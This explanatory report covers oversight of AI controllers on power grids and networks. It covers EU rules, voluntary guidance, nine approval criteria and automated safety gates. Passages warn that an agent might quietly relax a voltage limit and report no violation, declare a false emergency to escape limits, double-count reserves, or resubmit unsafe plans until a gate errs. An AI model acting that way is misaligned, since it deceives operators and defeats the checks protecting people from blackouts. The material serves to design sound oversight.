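The European Commission's 2017 guideline on electricity transmission system operation is a binding regulation for transmission operators in the European Union. Each operator must check whether its grid would meet the N-1 criterion for a list of possible failures, and prepare remedial actions if it would not. In Europe, the term "remedial action" includes manual measures, such as switching lines, redispatching generators or postponing maintenance.

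An operator choosing between remedial actions must consider their cost, their effectiveness, and what would happen if the action itself went wrong, for example if switching caused a short circuit. When an action affects neighboring grids, the operator must assess its effects jointly with the operators of those grids. E.ON made no such joint assessment before it joined the busbars at Landesbergen. The regulation does not require the grid to meet the N-1 criterion during a switching sequence, or while an operator is preparing and activating a remedial action. A slow switching sequence can therefore leave the grid vulnerable to a single failure without breaking the rule.

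The regulation calls automatic schemes "special protection schemes." The operator must evaluate what would happen if a scheme functioned incorrectly, and must coordinate its settings with affected neighbors. These duties resemble those in PRC-012-2, but the operator does the evaluation itself, without an outside reviewer such as the reliability coordinator.

The European regulation also requires operators to assess dynamic stability at least once a year. They must assess it more often if the grid would reach its stability limits before its ordinary limits, such as those on line loading.

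Suppose the lines between two regions can carry 1,000 MW before a single failure would overload one of them, and generators would fall out of step only above 1,300 MW. The line limit is well below the stability limit, so the operator can rely on studies done well in advance. If planned maintenance lowers the limits to 900 and 950 MW, they are close enough that the operator must assess stability a day ahead until the maintenance ends.

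Suppose an AI tool finds a switching configuration that raises the line limit from 1,000 to 1,400 MW and leaves the stability limit at 1,300 MW. The grid would then reach the stability limit first, and the yearly study would no longer be enough. The operator would have to assess stability at every stage of planning, and again soon after any significant change in the grid. A reviewer who checked only line loadings could not tell that the operator's duty had changed.

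### What the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The list of these systems adopted in 2024 includes AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Public telecommunication networks count as digital infrastructure. The list does not include oil pipelines.

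The term "safety component" leaves room for dispute. The Act's definition includes components whose failure would endanger people or property, which could cover a switching controller that might cause a blackout. But the explanatory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it and are not needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. On that reading, an AI system that runs part of the grid to save money might not qualify, even though it could do more damage than a pressure monitor. A listed system can also be exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human decision.

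Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

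The article does not require a person to approve each action in advance. An autopilot could comply if trained staff supervised it and could stop it, but compliance would not establish how much protection that supervision gives.

Stopping a grid controller does not always make the grid safe. In the earlier three-line example, the software had to close line C again before the evening peak. If an operator stopped the software in the afternoon with C open, the grid would be secure then, but the software would not close C when demand rose. The safe state for such a system has to include a plan for the following hours.

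The Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors from their interaction with people and other systems. A supplier might therefore test for conflicts between controllers, but the Act does not set a stability margin or require a simulation of the whole grid.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. In the meantime, a European operator that installs an AI controller has to follow the 2017 grid regulation, which applies whatever technology a controller uses.

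### Voluntary advice on AI in control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the most specific official advice on AI in operational technology, but it is explicitly voluntary. Nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber agency, published it in December 2025.

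The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend adding points at which a person can intervene. A safety threshold, a reading from a separate sensor or a change in the state of the equipment could prompt the intervention. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

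The agencies also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, either conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety. The AI may reach a threshold just when conditions are worst, so the people or programs that take over must be able to handle a stressed system. The agencies partly recognize this difficulty when they warn that staff may lose manual skills.

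Testing should begin on infrastructure built for the purpose, where simple simulations allow quick changes. As the AI system matures, operators can move to more realistic setups that include real hardware but are still separate from production. They should try the system in production only after enough of this testing, though the agencies do not say how much that is.

They also ask operators to set performance indicators for the AI's effectiveness. Their worked example, a hypothetical system that predicts generator failures, aims to cut downtime by 25 percent and maintenance costs by 15 percent. These are reasonable goals for a maintenance tool that only makes recommendations, but a controller could meet similar goals while reducing the stability margin.

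CISA and its partners name cascading failure as a risk and expect it to grow as AI couples actions more tightly, but they do not ask for any test of system-wide stability. Their tests of safety effects cover matters such as delay and compatibility, and their operating bounds apply to individual devices. An operator could follow this advice closely and still install one of the agents from the nine-bus experiment that were trained only on line limits, because the advice does not call for measuring damping.

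The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mainly suit ordinary information technology. For further reading, they list three documents from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, all on the security of AI models or their data. Security matters because an attacker who controls the AI may control the equipment, but even a perfectly secure controller can propose a destabilizing action.

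In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing a more specific profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced the profile in April. It will adapt NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk, with attention to predictable behavior, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. One example in the note is an AI system that predicts and maintains stability with verifiable performance guarantees. The note only describes what the profile should cover, so reviewers have nothing to apply yet. In September, NIST also published a draft revision of its guide to operational technology security, but the changes listed in the announcement, *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (NIST, 2026), do not mention AI.

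Grid regulators in North America have paid more attention in 2026 to the electricity that AI uses. In May, a NERC working group published a voluntary guideline on risks from large loads such as data centers, whose demand can drop suddenly or oscillate (Texas RE, *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*). In July, FERC ordered NERC to write binding standards for computing loads by the end of the year, according to Coyne. These rules may make the grid more stable, but they do not specify when an AI system may operate a circuit breaker. In May 2025, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, issued voluntary guidance on the ethical use of AI.

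### A fixed line or a case-by-case assessment

Some equipment suppliers want a clearer rule. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) draws on research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer at NERC, with a working group convened by the International Society of Automation (ISA). Participants included staff from ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric. The ISA published the briefing but has not adopted it as an official position.

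The group proposes a "bright line" beyond which generative AI may never act on its own. An AI's permitted actions depend on its type and on how much harm the system it controls could cause.

| Criticality of the controlled system | Generative AI | Other machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as systems whose misuse could cause a cascading outage | Guides the operator, who decides | May act on its own |
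| Middle | Informs the operator, who decides | May act on its own |
| Lowest | May take limited actions on its own | May act fully on its own |

In practice, the permission changes between the middle and lowest levels, because the group's table requires a human decision for generative AI at both the highest and middle levels. The group, however, draws the line between those two levels.

Generative AI is treated differently because it can answer the same question differently each time. Engineers can test a deterministic system and rely on the result because the system always gives the same output for the same input. The group also argues that engineers can largely verify machine-learning algorithms from their equations, but that generative models are too complex for this.

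A limit that regulators set in advance is most useful against gradual change, because it does not move as a system's record improves. The briefing describes an imagined control room where operators find an AI tool helpful, come to depend on it and eventually let it operate breakers because it is faster and makes fewer mistakes than they do. Each step looks reasonable given the tool's record, but a record of ordinary days contains little evidence about rare disasters. Reviewers who assess each step separately could therefore approve them all and end up allowing a level of autonomy that nobody would have approved at the start.

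A clear rule would also help suppliers, who sell similar equipment to many sectors. According to the briefing, most of the 16 US critical infrastructure sectors have no regulator with binding rules on these matters, and companies hesitate to invest when they do not know what authorities will allow.

The argument for individual assessment is that the type of AI is a poor guide to the harm an action could do. The two controllers on the delayed queue were fully deterministic but unstable together. Conventional programs emptied DynamoDB's address record. The briefing itself describes an invented incident in which an operator relied on a wrong machine-learning forecast and electric vehicle chargers overloaded part of a local grid. The error came from the kind of AI that the proposal would allow to act alone, and having a human make the decision did not prevent the overload. In its analysis of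 the incident, the group recommends software checks against live data.

Under a case-by-case approach, an operator weighs the benefits and risks of each use. CISA and its partners recommend starting this way, and comparing the proposed technology with simpler technology that might do the job. The assessment could allow a language model to make small, reversible changes and forbid a deterministic controller to make large ones, consistent with Tapia and colleagues' finding that the size of each move caused the most damage. However, the operator who wants the savings usually makes the assessment, and may underestimate a risk that falls mostly on its neighbors.

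The two sides disagree most sharply over whether a program can replace the human decision. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* describes how engineers faced a similar problem when digital controls became too complex to verify. For some extremely high-impact systems, they surrounded the complex device with a simple logic device that they could test fully and that kept the complex device within set bounds. A gate could do the same for generative AI by blocking any action outside a tested envelope. In highly critical systems, the proposal requires a human decision even with such a gate. That caution is justified if nobody can specify an envelope that guarantees stability, since a simple device can enforce a limit on line loading much more easily than it can calculate damping.

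The "limited impact" category in PRC-012-2 depends on whether a scheme could destabilize the grid by acting wrongly or by failing to act, and an independent reviewer makes that judgment for each scheme. The category shows that rules can set a fixed threshold without basing it on the type of AI. Potential impact is a better basis than determinism for deciding how much freedom a controller gets, because it concerns the harm that the rules are meant to prevent. It is also slower and more expensive to use, since someone has to study each system before anyone knows which rules apply.

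## What should an action satisfy before it is approved?

NERC's "limited impact" category depends on a study of how much harm a whole scheme could do. A reviewer deciding on a single command needs more than such a study, because an action that is normally harmless can be wrong at a particular moment. The table lists nine criteria for that decision.

| Criterion | Test | If the action fails | Origin |
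|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Authority and purpose | The proposer may give this command, and it addresses a real problem | Refuse, or refer it to someone with authority | Existing |
| 2. Current, trustworthy data | The state estimate is recent and agrees with independent measurements | Wait for better data | Extended |
| 3. Limits after the action | Flows and voltages stay within limits at every step | Reject, or change the order of steps | Existing |
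| 4. Limits after the next failure | The system meets the N-1 criterion | Reject, unless a prepared plan can fix the overload in time | Existing |
| 5. Stability margin | Damping and the distance to voltage collapse stay above set minimums | Reject, or run a fuller study | Extended |
| 6. Compatibility | The action passes together with other controls and pending actions | Delay one action, or review them jointly | Extended |
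| 7. Tolerable errors | The result is acceptable if the action is late, partial, repeated or unintended | Rewrite the command | Extended |
| 8. Limited size and rate, with a way back | The step is small enough to observe and undo | Split it into smaller steps | Extended |
| 9. Monitoring, abort conditions and expiry | Someone or something will notice a bad result and stop | Withhold approval until this is in place | Extended |

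Grid operators already apply the criteria marked "existing", and they apply those marked "extended" in narrower forms or in particular cases. No rulebook requires all nine for every automated action. That broader requirement is a synthesis of the rules, outages and experiments described so far.

### A request to open a line

Three equal lines supply a city that draws 180 MW. Each line can carry 100 MW and now carries 60 MW. The city's voltage is 107 percent of normal, above the 105 percent limit, and an AI system proposes disconnecting one line to lower it.

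Operators do switch off lines to lower the voltage, because lightly loaded lines tend to raise it, as they did in Iberia. PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, keeps a list of switching options for its control room. When voltage is high at the Ox and Glebe substations, operators are to study opening a 230-kV line between them. The *Victorian Minimum System Load Procedure Overview* (2024), from Australia's national energy market operator, AEMO, describes a similar measure. AEMO may need to switch off 500-kV lines in Victoria, which reduces the power the state can export.

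Suppose that opening one of the city's lines would lower the voltage by three percentage points, to 104 percent.

### Who is asking, and on what data

The reviewer first checks that the AI system is authorized to switch this line. Authority often involves several companies, and many entries in PJM's list require the agreement of the equipment's owner or a neighboring operator. The reviewer also needs to know the action's purpose to look for other ways to achieve it and to tell afterwards whether the action worked.

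*A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent that finds no solution within the limits may also relax one of them without authorization. The next check may then miss the violation because it uses the relaxed limit. In the city's case, an agent could raise the voltage limit to 107 percent and report no violation. The reviewer should therefore take its limits from a source that the proposer cannot edit.

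The data used to approve an action need a maximum age. The European Commission's grid regulation, *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), requires operators to analyze possible failures at least every 15 minutes, but a 15-minute-old result may not describe the grid when switching occurs.

Recent data can also be wrong. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, simulated a local grid where an attacker falsified readings from solar plants. A gate that used the same data as the proposer approved 95 percent of unsafe requests, while one that also checked customers' electricity meters approved 3.1 percent. If a second voltage sensor in the city read 103 percent, there might be no problem to solve, and the reviewer should wait until someone finds out which sensor is right.

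### What state the grid would be in

With one line open, the other two carry 90 MW each and the voltage is 104 percent, so the action meets every present limit.

An action with several steps has to meet the limits after each step. PJM has a switching option that opens two breakers at its Brighton substation, and it tells operators to study each breaker separately first, because opening one could overload another. Zhang and colleagues expect AI agents to be prone to producing plans whose final state meets the N-1 criterion but whose intermediate states break limits.

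The city's request has only one step, but it fails the next check. If either remaining line fails, the other would have to carry 180 MW, or 180 percent of its rating, so it would disconnect and the city would lose power. With all three lines in service, the same failure would leave two lines carrying 90 MW each.

Opening a line would be acceptable when the city draws no more than 100 MW, perhaps at night, because a single line can carry that much. It may also be acceptable at slightly higher loads. AEMO's *Power System Security Guidelines* (2024) let a planned outage proceed if the flow after a failure would exceed a line's continuous rating but stay within its short-term rating, provided the line's owner has a plan for reducing the flow in time. If the city draws 110 MW and each line can carry 115 MW for 15 minutes, operators would have 15 minutes after a failure to reclose the third line.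 No realistic short-term rating would be high enough for a load of 180 MW.

European law might not forbid the opening even at 180 MW. The regulation exempts operators from the N-1 criterion when the consequences stay local, unless their country decides otherwise, and the loss of one city might count as local. Criterion 4 is stricter because both the city's residents and the wider grid need protection.

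The proposal also fails the stability check. Suppose the three lines together could deliver 450 MW before the voltage collapsed. The formula given earlier for a city supplied through a reactance then gives a limit of 300 MW for two lines and 150 MW for one. So even if the last line could withstand the overload, it could not deliver 180 MW.

There is no standard minimum for the stability margin, as the different damping requirements described earlier show, so each operator has to set one for its own grid. The reviewer should check that the grid would meet that minimum both right after the action and after the next failure.

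### A safer way to lower the voltage

The reviewer rejects the request and explains that losing another line would put 180 MW on a line rated for 100 MW. The proposer can then look for a method that keeps all three lines in service. The European regulation lists several, including adjusting transformers, switching capacitors or reactors, and asking power plants to change their reactive power.

Suppose that the city's substation has an unused reactor that would also lower the voltage by three points.

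| | Do nothing | Open a line | Connect the reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage now | 107% | 104% | 104% |
| Line loading now | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Line loading after one line fails | 90% | 180% | 90% |
| Voltage after one line fails | 104% | City loses power | 101% |

The reactor lowers the voltage as much as opening a line would, without using up the spare capacity that protects the city from the next failure. It also reduces the load at which the voltage would collapse, but only by about 5 percent. After a line failure, the city could still draw well over 250 MW before the voltage collapsed.

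If the reactor were out of service, a nearby generator might be able to absorb more reactive power, but the reviewer would have to check that the generator had capacity left. *RestoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that repair failed grid simulations, includes this check and rejects any request to lower a generator's voltage setting if the generator already absorbs as much reactive power as it can.

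### Other controls and imperfect commands

Connecting the reactor still has to meet the remaining criteria. An automatic controller at the next substation might respond to the lower voltage by connecting capacitors, which would cancel the effect. A crew might already have permission to take one of the three lines out of service at 5 p.m. The reviewer therefore needs a list of active controllers and pending approved actions, and has to test their combined effect with the reactor connected.

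The list should also include promises of reserve capacity. Zhang and colleagues describe how AI agents that delegate tasks to one another could promise the same physical resource twice. If two agents each count the same 20 MW battery as reserve, the total promised is 40 MW, but only 20 MW is available.

The European regulation already requires an operator to tell affected neighbors in advance about changes to lines that those neighbors include in their own failure studies. An AI system that acts within minutes would need to give this notice automatically.

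Criterion 7 extends the European duty to consider how a corrective action could go wrong. Repeated commands are a particular concern with automation, because programs often retry when they get no confirmation.

A command should be safe to repeat, because it may be sent again if it succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. If the original command had been "open the line with the lowest flow," a repeat would open a second line, and the last line would have to carry 180 MW even though no equipment had failed. Repeating "put line C in the open position" has no further effect. The reactor command should also be checked for repetition. If the substation had two reactors and a repeated command connected both, the voltage would be 101 percent, or 98 percent after a line failure, which would be acceptable if the lower limit were 95 percent.

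A late command can also do harm. By evening, higher demand might already have lowered the voltage, and the reactor could then push it too low.

### Limits on the approval itself

A small action does less damage if the reviewer approves it by mistake. When Britain's grid operator tested software for relieving overloads, it allowed at most six switching changes per solution, according to NewGrid's *Congestion Mitigation with Grid Enhancing Technologies* (2022). Each change had to relieve at least 10 MW, and none could leave customers dependent on a single line. The 10 MW minimum is useful because each switching operation carries some risk, which a tiny benefit would not justify.

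Rate limits give other equipment time to respond. At the start of a planned line outage, AEMO lets the flow from Victoria to South Australia over the Heywood link fall by at most 30 MW every five minutes, so a reduction of 300 MW takes at least 50 minutes. If the flow changed faster, power plants on either side might not be able to adjust in time.

Some actions can be tried in part before they are approved in full. When a request would let solar plants produce more, Xia's gate can allow a quarter or half of the increase, then compare the measured rise in voltage with the predicted one. If the two differ too much, it rejects the rest. A partial trial would not work for opening a line, because a circuit breaker is either open or closed.

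The means of reversing an action needs its own check. Disconnecting the reactor would undo its effect almost at once. Reclosing a line is less certain, because its breaker may fail or the voltages at its two ends may have drifted too far apart. For planned switching, AEMO requires plans that cover a circuit breaker failing to close. AEMO's *Outage Assessment* (2024) also requires reviewers to consider how the grid would return to a secure state within 30 minutes of a failure. It applies the same assessment to lines that operators switch off to control voltage.

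The approval should expire, because the conditions behind it change. Under AEMO's 2024 guidelines, if switching has not begun 15 minutes after the scheduled start, AEMO may warn that permission will lapse unless the work finishes within another 15. The operators then have to prepare the grid again. (AEMO's *Power system operating procedures* lists a July 2026 version of the guidelines, so these details may have changed.)

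MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, has longer delays. Its review of requests to reconfigure the grid has screening, evaluation, implementation and exit phases. Evaluation takes about 15 business days on average, according to Brattle's *Topology Optimization Case Studies* (2024), and MISO approved 6 of 16 requests between June 2023 and March 2024. Conditions can change greatly in three weeks, so MISO makes an approved change only if real-time conditions allow it, according to EPRI's *Transmission Topology Optimization*.

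The deadline for starting an action is different from the deadline for ending the state it creates. Suppose the city draws 80 MW at 2 a.m. and the reviewer lets operators open a line until morning. If demand will pass 100 MW at 6 a.m., the line must be back in service before then, perhaps by 5:30. A separate program or person should be responsible for reclosing it, in case the AI system has stopped working.

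An approval for the reactor could then read as follows:

- Connect reactor 1 at the city substation between 2:00 and 2:10 p.m., provided that all three lines are in service and the voltage is above 105 percent.
- Disconnect it and alert an operator if the voltage has not fallen by two to four points within a minute.
- Disconnect it whenever the voltage falls below 98 percent.
- Review the arrangement again at 5 p.m., before the maintenance crew begins.

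*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar bundle for changes to computer networks: the proposed change, its preconditions, the completed checks, a plan for introducing it in stages, the conditions for reversing it, and links to the evidence.

### Why doing nothing needs the same review

Blocking an action leaves the system as it is, which may also be dangerous. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, warn that AI systems in critical infrastructure can cause harm by failing to act as well as by acting wrongly, and the same applies to a gate that blocks actions. In the city, doing nothing fails criterion 3 because the voltage is already too high. A reviewer who only rejected the line opening would leave the voltage too high.

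The comparison has to cover the same period and the same possible failures for each option. For example, PJM's list includes opening a breaker at another substation as an option operators can study to relieve an overload on its High Ridge–Howard line. This reduces the present overload by about 10 percent but may worsen the overload that would follow another failure. Checking only present flows would therefore favor opening the breaker, even though considering the next failure might favor leaving it closed.

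Sometimes waiting is the best choice. If a disturbance leaves only a weak link available between two Australian regions, AEMO prefers to keep them separate until a stronger link is ready. If they were reconnected sooner, a generator failure could cause power swings that the weak link could not withstand.

When doing nothing passes every check, an action needs a benefit large enough to justify its risk. If doing nothing fails any check, the reviewer should look for the best available alternative and set a time to revisit the decision.

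### What changes in an emergency

Operators cannot always meet every criterion. Under the European regulation, a grid is in the normal state if it is within its limits and would still be within them after any failure on the operator's list, once operators had taken corrective action. It is in the alert state if it is within its limits now but at least one listed failure would push it outside them even after corrective action. It is in the emergency state if it is already outside a limit or meets one of several other conditions.

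The invented city is already in an emergency by this definition, because its voltage exceeds the limit. But the reactor solves the problem without violating any criterion, so the emergency alone does not justify opening a line.

Suppose instead that the reactor is broken, the voltage has reached 109 percent and is rising, and nearby power plants will disconnect at 110 percent. Operators can start another generator to lower the voltage, but this takes ten minutes. Opening a line for those ten minutes might now be the better choice. If each line fails twice a year on average, the chance that one of the two remaining lines fails in that time is about 1 in 13,000. The chance that the plants disconnect if nobody acts is probably far higher.

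The reviewer can also limit the harm if a line fails. An approved scheme could immediately disconnect 80 MW of customers, leaving 100 MW on the last line, so only part of the city would lose power.

An emergency can justify using short-term ratings, giving neighbors less notice and accepting a brief violation of the N-1 criterion. AEMO already allows up to five minutes without N-1 security during planned switching, if the parties have an agreed plan. The other criteria matter more than usual in an emergency, because bad data and conflicting commands are particularly dangerous when the grid has little margin. The approval should also expire sooner.

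The operator should define the relaxed thresholds in advance, and someone other than the proposer should decide when they apply. Otherwise an AI agent could declare an emergency whenever the normal limits blocked its plan. AEMO's guidelines suggest that when its normal constraints are not enough, it should first ask equipment owners for revised ratings, then consider agreed plans and changes to the network, and use manual load shedding last.

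### Fixed limits or estimated risk

The emergency calculation weighed probability and consequence, whereas the ordinary N-1 check did not. Under a fixed limit, the line opening fails at 180 MW however unlikely another failure is. Risk-based approval would compare the expected harm of each option. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, express this as

$$\text{expected harm} = p \times s \times b$$

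where $p$ is the probability of a harmful action, $s$ its severity and $b$ its "blast radius," meaning how much of the system it affects.

Fixed limits reject an action that would put 101 MW on a 100 MW line after a failure and accept one that would put 99 MW on it, although the danger is nearly the same. They also don't distinguish between a village and a large city, or between a calm day and a storm. If a storm made line failures 100 times as frequent, a risk calculation would show the chance of losing the city during a ten-minute opening rising from 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 130.

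The case for fixed limits is stronger when a system makes many decisions. An AI system that took a 1-in-13,000 risk of a blackout 100 times a day across a country's cities would cause nearly three blackouts a year, even though the risk from each action looks negligible. Nobody has good data on how often a new AI system makes rare errors, so the estimate of $p$ may be little more than a guess. A flow limit is much easier for an outsider to check than that estimate.

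In practice, operators already combine the two approaches by keeping the limit fixed and choosing which failures to plan for according to risk. AEMO normally plans for the loss of a single component. When bushfires or lightning make the loss of two lines at once reasonably possible, it can add that event to the failures the grid must survive. The European regulation likewise requires operators to plan for an exceptional failure when weather makes it much more likely or when its impact would be high.

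Bilal and colleagues propose a risk score for network changes:

$$\text{Risk} = \alpha\,\text{Blast} + \beta\,\text{Novelty} + \gamma\,(1 - \text{Coverage})$$

Novelty measures how much the change differs from known safe ones, and coverage measures how much of the change the tests exercise. The operator chooses the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. A weighted sum can hide a serious problem. If each term runs from 0 to 1 and the weights and threshold are all 1, a familiar, fully tested change that affects 90 percent of the network scores 0.9 and passes.

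Their gate also requires every change to pass fixed policy and safety checks, so a change that fails one is not approved even if its risk score is low. This seems the best arrangement for routine automated actions. The risk estimate can make approval stricter than the fixed limits require, but not looser. Loosening a limit should require the emergency procedure.

### The same criteria on a communication network

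Most of the criteria apply to communication networks with different measurements.

| Criterion | What to test on a communication network |
|---|---|
| Limits after the action | Traffic reaches its destination, forbidden traffic stays blocked, and link loads and delays stay within limits |
| Limits after the next failure | The same holds after the loss of any link, router or site |
| Stability margin | Routes settle and queues clear after a surge, even with retries |
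| Tolerable errors | Partly completed changes do not send traffic in circles |
| Limited size, with a way back | A few devices change first, and engineers can still reach them if the change fails |

Suppose three links, each able to carry 100 gigabits per second, carry 180 in total, and an AI system proposes switching one off to save energy. If another link then fails, the last one cannot carry 80 of the 180 gigabits per second. The arithmetic matches the power example, but an overloaded data link usually delays or drops some of the traffic instead of disconnecting, and many programs respond by sending more slowly. A network operator might therefore tolerate a brief overload that a grid operator could not, unless retries could keep the overload going.

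Partly completed changes are a greater concern on these networks, because hundreds of devices may update at different times. Bilal and colleagues recommend that the safety conditions hold in every intermediate state. Suppose router A sends traffic for a destination through router B, which delivers it. An engineer wants to reverse this, so that A delivers the traffic and B sends its share through A. If B changes first, each router sends the traffic to the other and none arrives, whereas the traffic arrives throughout if A changes first. A check of only the final configuration would approve both orders.

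Reversing a change is often faster on a network than on a power grid, since a device can restore its old configuration in seconds. But the command to restore it may have to travel over the network that the change has just broken. Facebook's engineers faced a similar problem in 2021. As a safeguard, each device can restore its old settings automatically unless it receives a confirmation within a few minutes.

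### Actions that nobody can undo

Monitoring and reversal reduce harm only if the action's effects can still be stopped or undone. If a bad routing change costs a company the same amount every hour, a monitor that lets operators reverse it after six minutes instead of ten hours prevents 99 percent of the loss. But noticing after six minutes that an action has deleted the only copy of a database prevents none of the loss. Operators of physical infrastructure also cannot recall contaminated water that people have already drunk, or repair a burnt-out transformer with a command.

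Nagaraj and Lee, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, prove in a mathematical model of AI agents in finance that neither detection nor reversal can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the action in time. A gate that stops a command before it reaches the equipment is a form of prevention, so the result does not show that gates are useless.

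A gate can still make mistakes. If an AI system proposed 100 unsafe deletions a year and the gate approved 1 percent of them, the company would expect one irreversible loss a year. If the system had no permission to delete anything, it could not cause that loss. Operators should therefore restrict irreversible actions before the system starts work, by withholding permissions or fitting physical limits, such as a dosing pump too small to add a dangerous amount of chemical.

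Redesign can make some irreversible actions reversible. For example, a "delete" command could move data to storage that the AI system cannot reach, and a separate process could remove it after 30 days. If an action cannot be redesigned this way but is sometimes necessary, the operator can require a new authorization each time from someone who has seen exactly what the command will destroy.

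## How does an automated gate test an action, and when is it wrong?

A person could work through the nine criteria for one switching request, but an AI agent may propose a new action every few minutes, so operators need an automated gate to do most of the checking. The gate tests a prediction of what the action will do, so its result can be no more reliable than that prediction.

### From command to decision

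*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a simple gate for AI agents that operate a power grid. The agents have no access to the grid's controls, so each command has to pass through the gate.

The gate first checks the command's form. It accepts only four types of command: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect some customers, or do nothing. The command must name real equipment and give numbers within a permitted range. This stops an agent from inventing commands, but a correctly written command can still cut off part of the grid.

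The gate then predicts the result on a network twin. Let $x$ be the state estimate, $a$ the proposed action and $\hat{f}(x,a)$ the state that the twin predicts. The gate also holds a set $S$ of acceptable states, in which the grid is still in one piece, lines and generators are within their limits, and not too many customers have lost power. It calculates

$$G(x,a) = \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is well formed}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\hat{f}(x,a) \in S]$$

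Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 if false. The gate releases the command only if $G = 1$. Otherwise it sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits the action would break, and escalates the case to a person or a separately certified controller.

This rule ignores the next failure. In the earlier example of a city with three lines, opening one line left the other two at 90 percent of their limits. Rafy's rule would release that command, although one more line failure would black out the city. To include the N-1 criterion, the gate has to repeat the prediction for each outage $o$ on its list $\mathcal{O}$ and require

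$$\hat{f}(x,a,o) \in S \quad \text{for every } o \in \mathcal{O}$$

as well as for the case with no outage.

Some gates send a blocked proposal back for revision. In *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), which concerns data centers and the networks between them, the gate adds a constraint that rules out the rejected plan, and the optimizer searches again. This is useful, but it also gives the proposer more chances to get an unsafe action approved by mistake. Suppose a gate wrongly approves 3 percent of unsafe proposals. If the proposer submits 20 different unsafe versions and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is approved is 46 percent. A gate should therefore limit the number of tries before it escalates.

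### What each simulation adds and costs

The twin can run three kinds of calculation, each much slower than the last. A steady-state calculation finds the flows and voltages the grid would settle at after the action. A contingency calculation repeats this for each possible failure. A time-domain simulation follows the grid through a disturbance in small time steps, and can show generators falling out of step or a voltage that keeps dropping.

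Suppose a large grid has 5,000 outages on its list and one steady-state calculation takes 20 milliseconds. A time-domain simulation covers 20 seconds in 5-millisecond steps, so it has 4,000 steps, and each takes about as long as one steady-state calculation.

| Calculation | What it can miss | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Steady state after the action | The effect of the next failure | 0.02 seconds |
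| Steady state after each of 5,000 outages | Whether the grid ever reaches those states | 100 seconds |
| Time-domain simulation of 20 outages | The other 4,980 outages | 27 minutes |
| Time-domain simulation of all 5,000 | Behavior that the equipment models leave out | 4.6 days |

A hundred processors would cut the last figure to a little over an hour, which is still too slow for an overloaded line. A gate can use the contingency results to pick a few outages for time-domain simulation, but the outage that loads the lines most heavily may not cause the worst swings, so the gate should also simulate outages that earlier stability studies found dangerous.

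Rafy's gate usually tests an action in less than half a millisecond, because it runs one linear steady-state calculation on a grid with only 14 buses. The calculation leaves out voltage and dynamics.

### Proving that a system will settle

Engineers can sometimes prove that a system is stable without simulating every disturbance. They look for a Lyapunov function, a number that is zero at the system's target, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the system runs. For a ball rolling in a bowl, that number is its energy. Friction keeps reducing it, so the ball has to come to rest at the bottom.

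The data queue with delayed measurements, described earlier, has a particularly neat one. Its error follows the rule $x(t+1) = x(t) - k\,x(t-1)$. Define

$$V(t) = x(t)^2 - x(t)\,x(t-1) + k\,x(t-1)^2$$

Putting the controller's rule into this formula gives $V(t+1) = k\,V(t)$. For $k$ between 0.25 and 1, $V$ is positive whenever there is an error, and it shrinks at every step. (Smaller values of $k$ need a different function.)

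| Step | Error, $k = 0.6$ | $V$ | Error, $k = 1.2$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.20 | 1.44 |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.22 | −1.40 | 1.73 |

With two controllers ($k = 1.2$), $V$ rises by 20 percent in the first step even though the error shrinks. A gate that calculated $V$ would reject the pair at once, because $V$ also accounts for the old measurement that the controllers will still respond to.

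On a power grid, a function of this sort resembles the energy in the generators' swings. Suppose a grid can absorb 100 units of this energy before a generator falls out of step. A short circuit lasting a tenth of a second adds 40 units, so the generators stay in step. If opening a line lowers the limit to 35 units, the same short circuit will push a generator out of step. A gate could compare the added energy with the limit much faster than it could run a full simulation.

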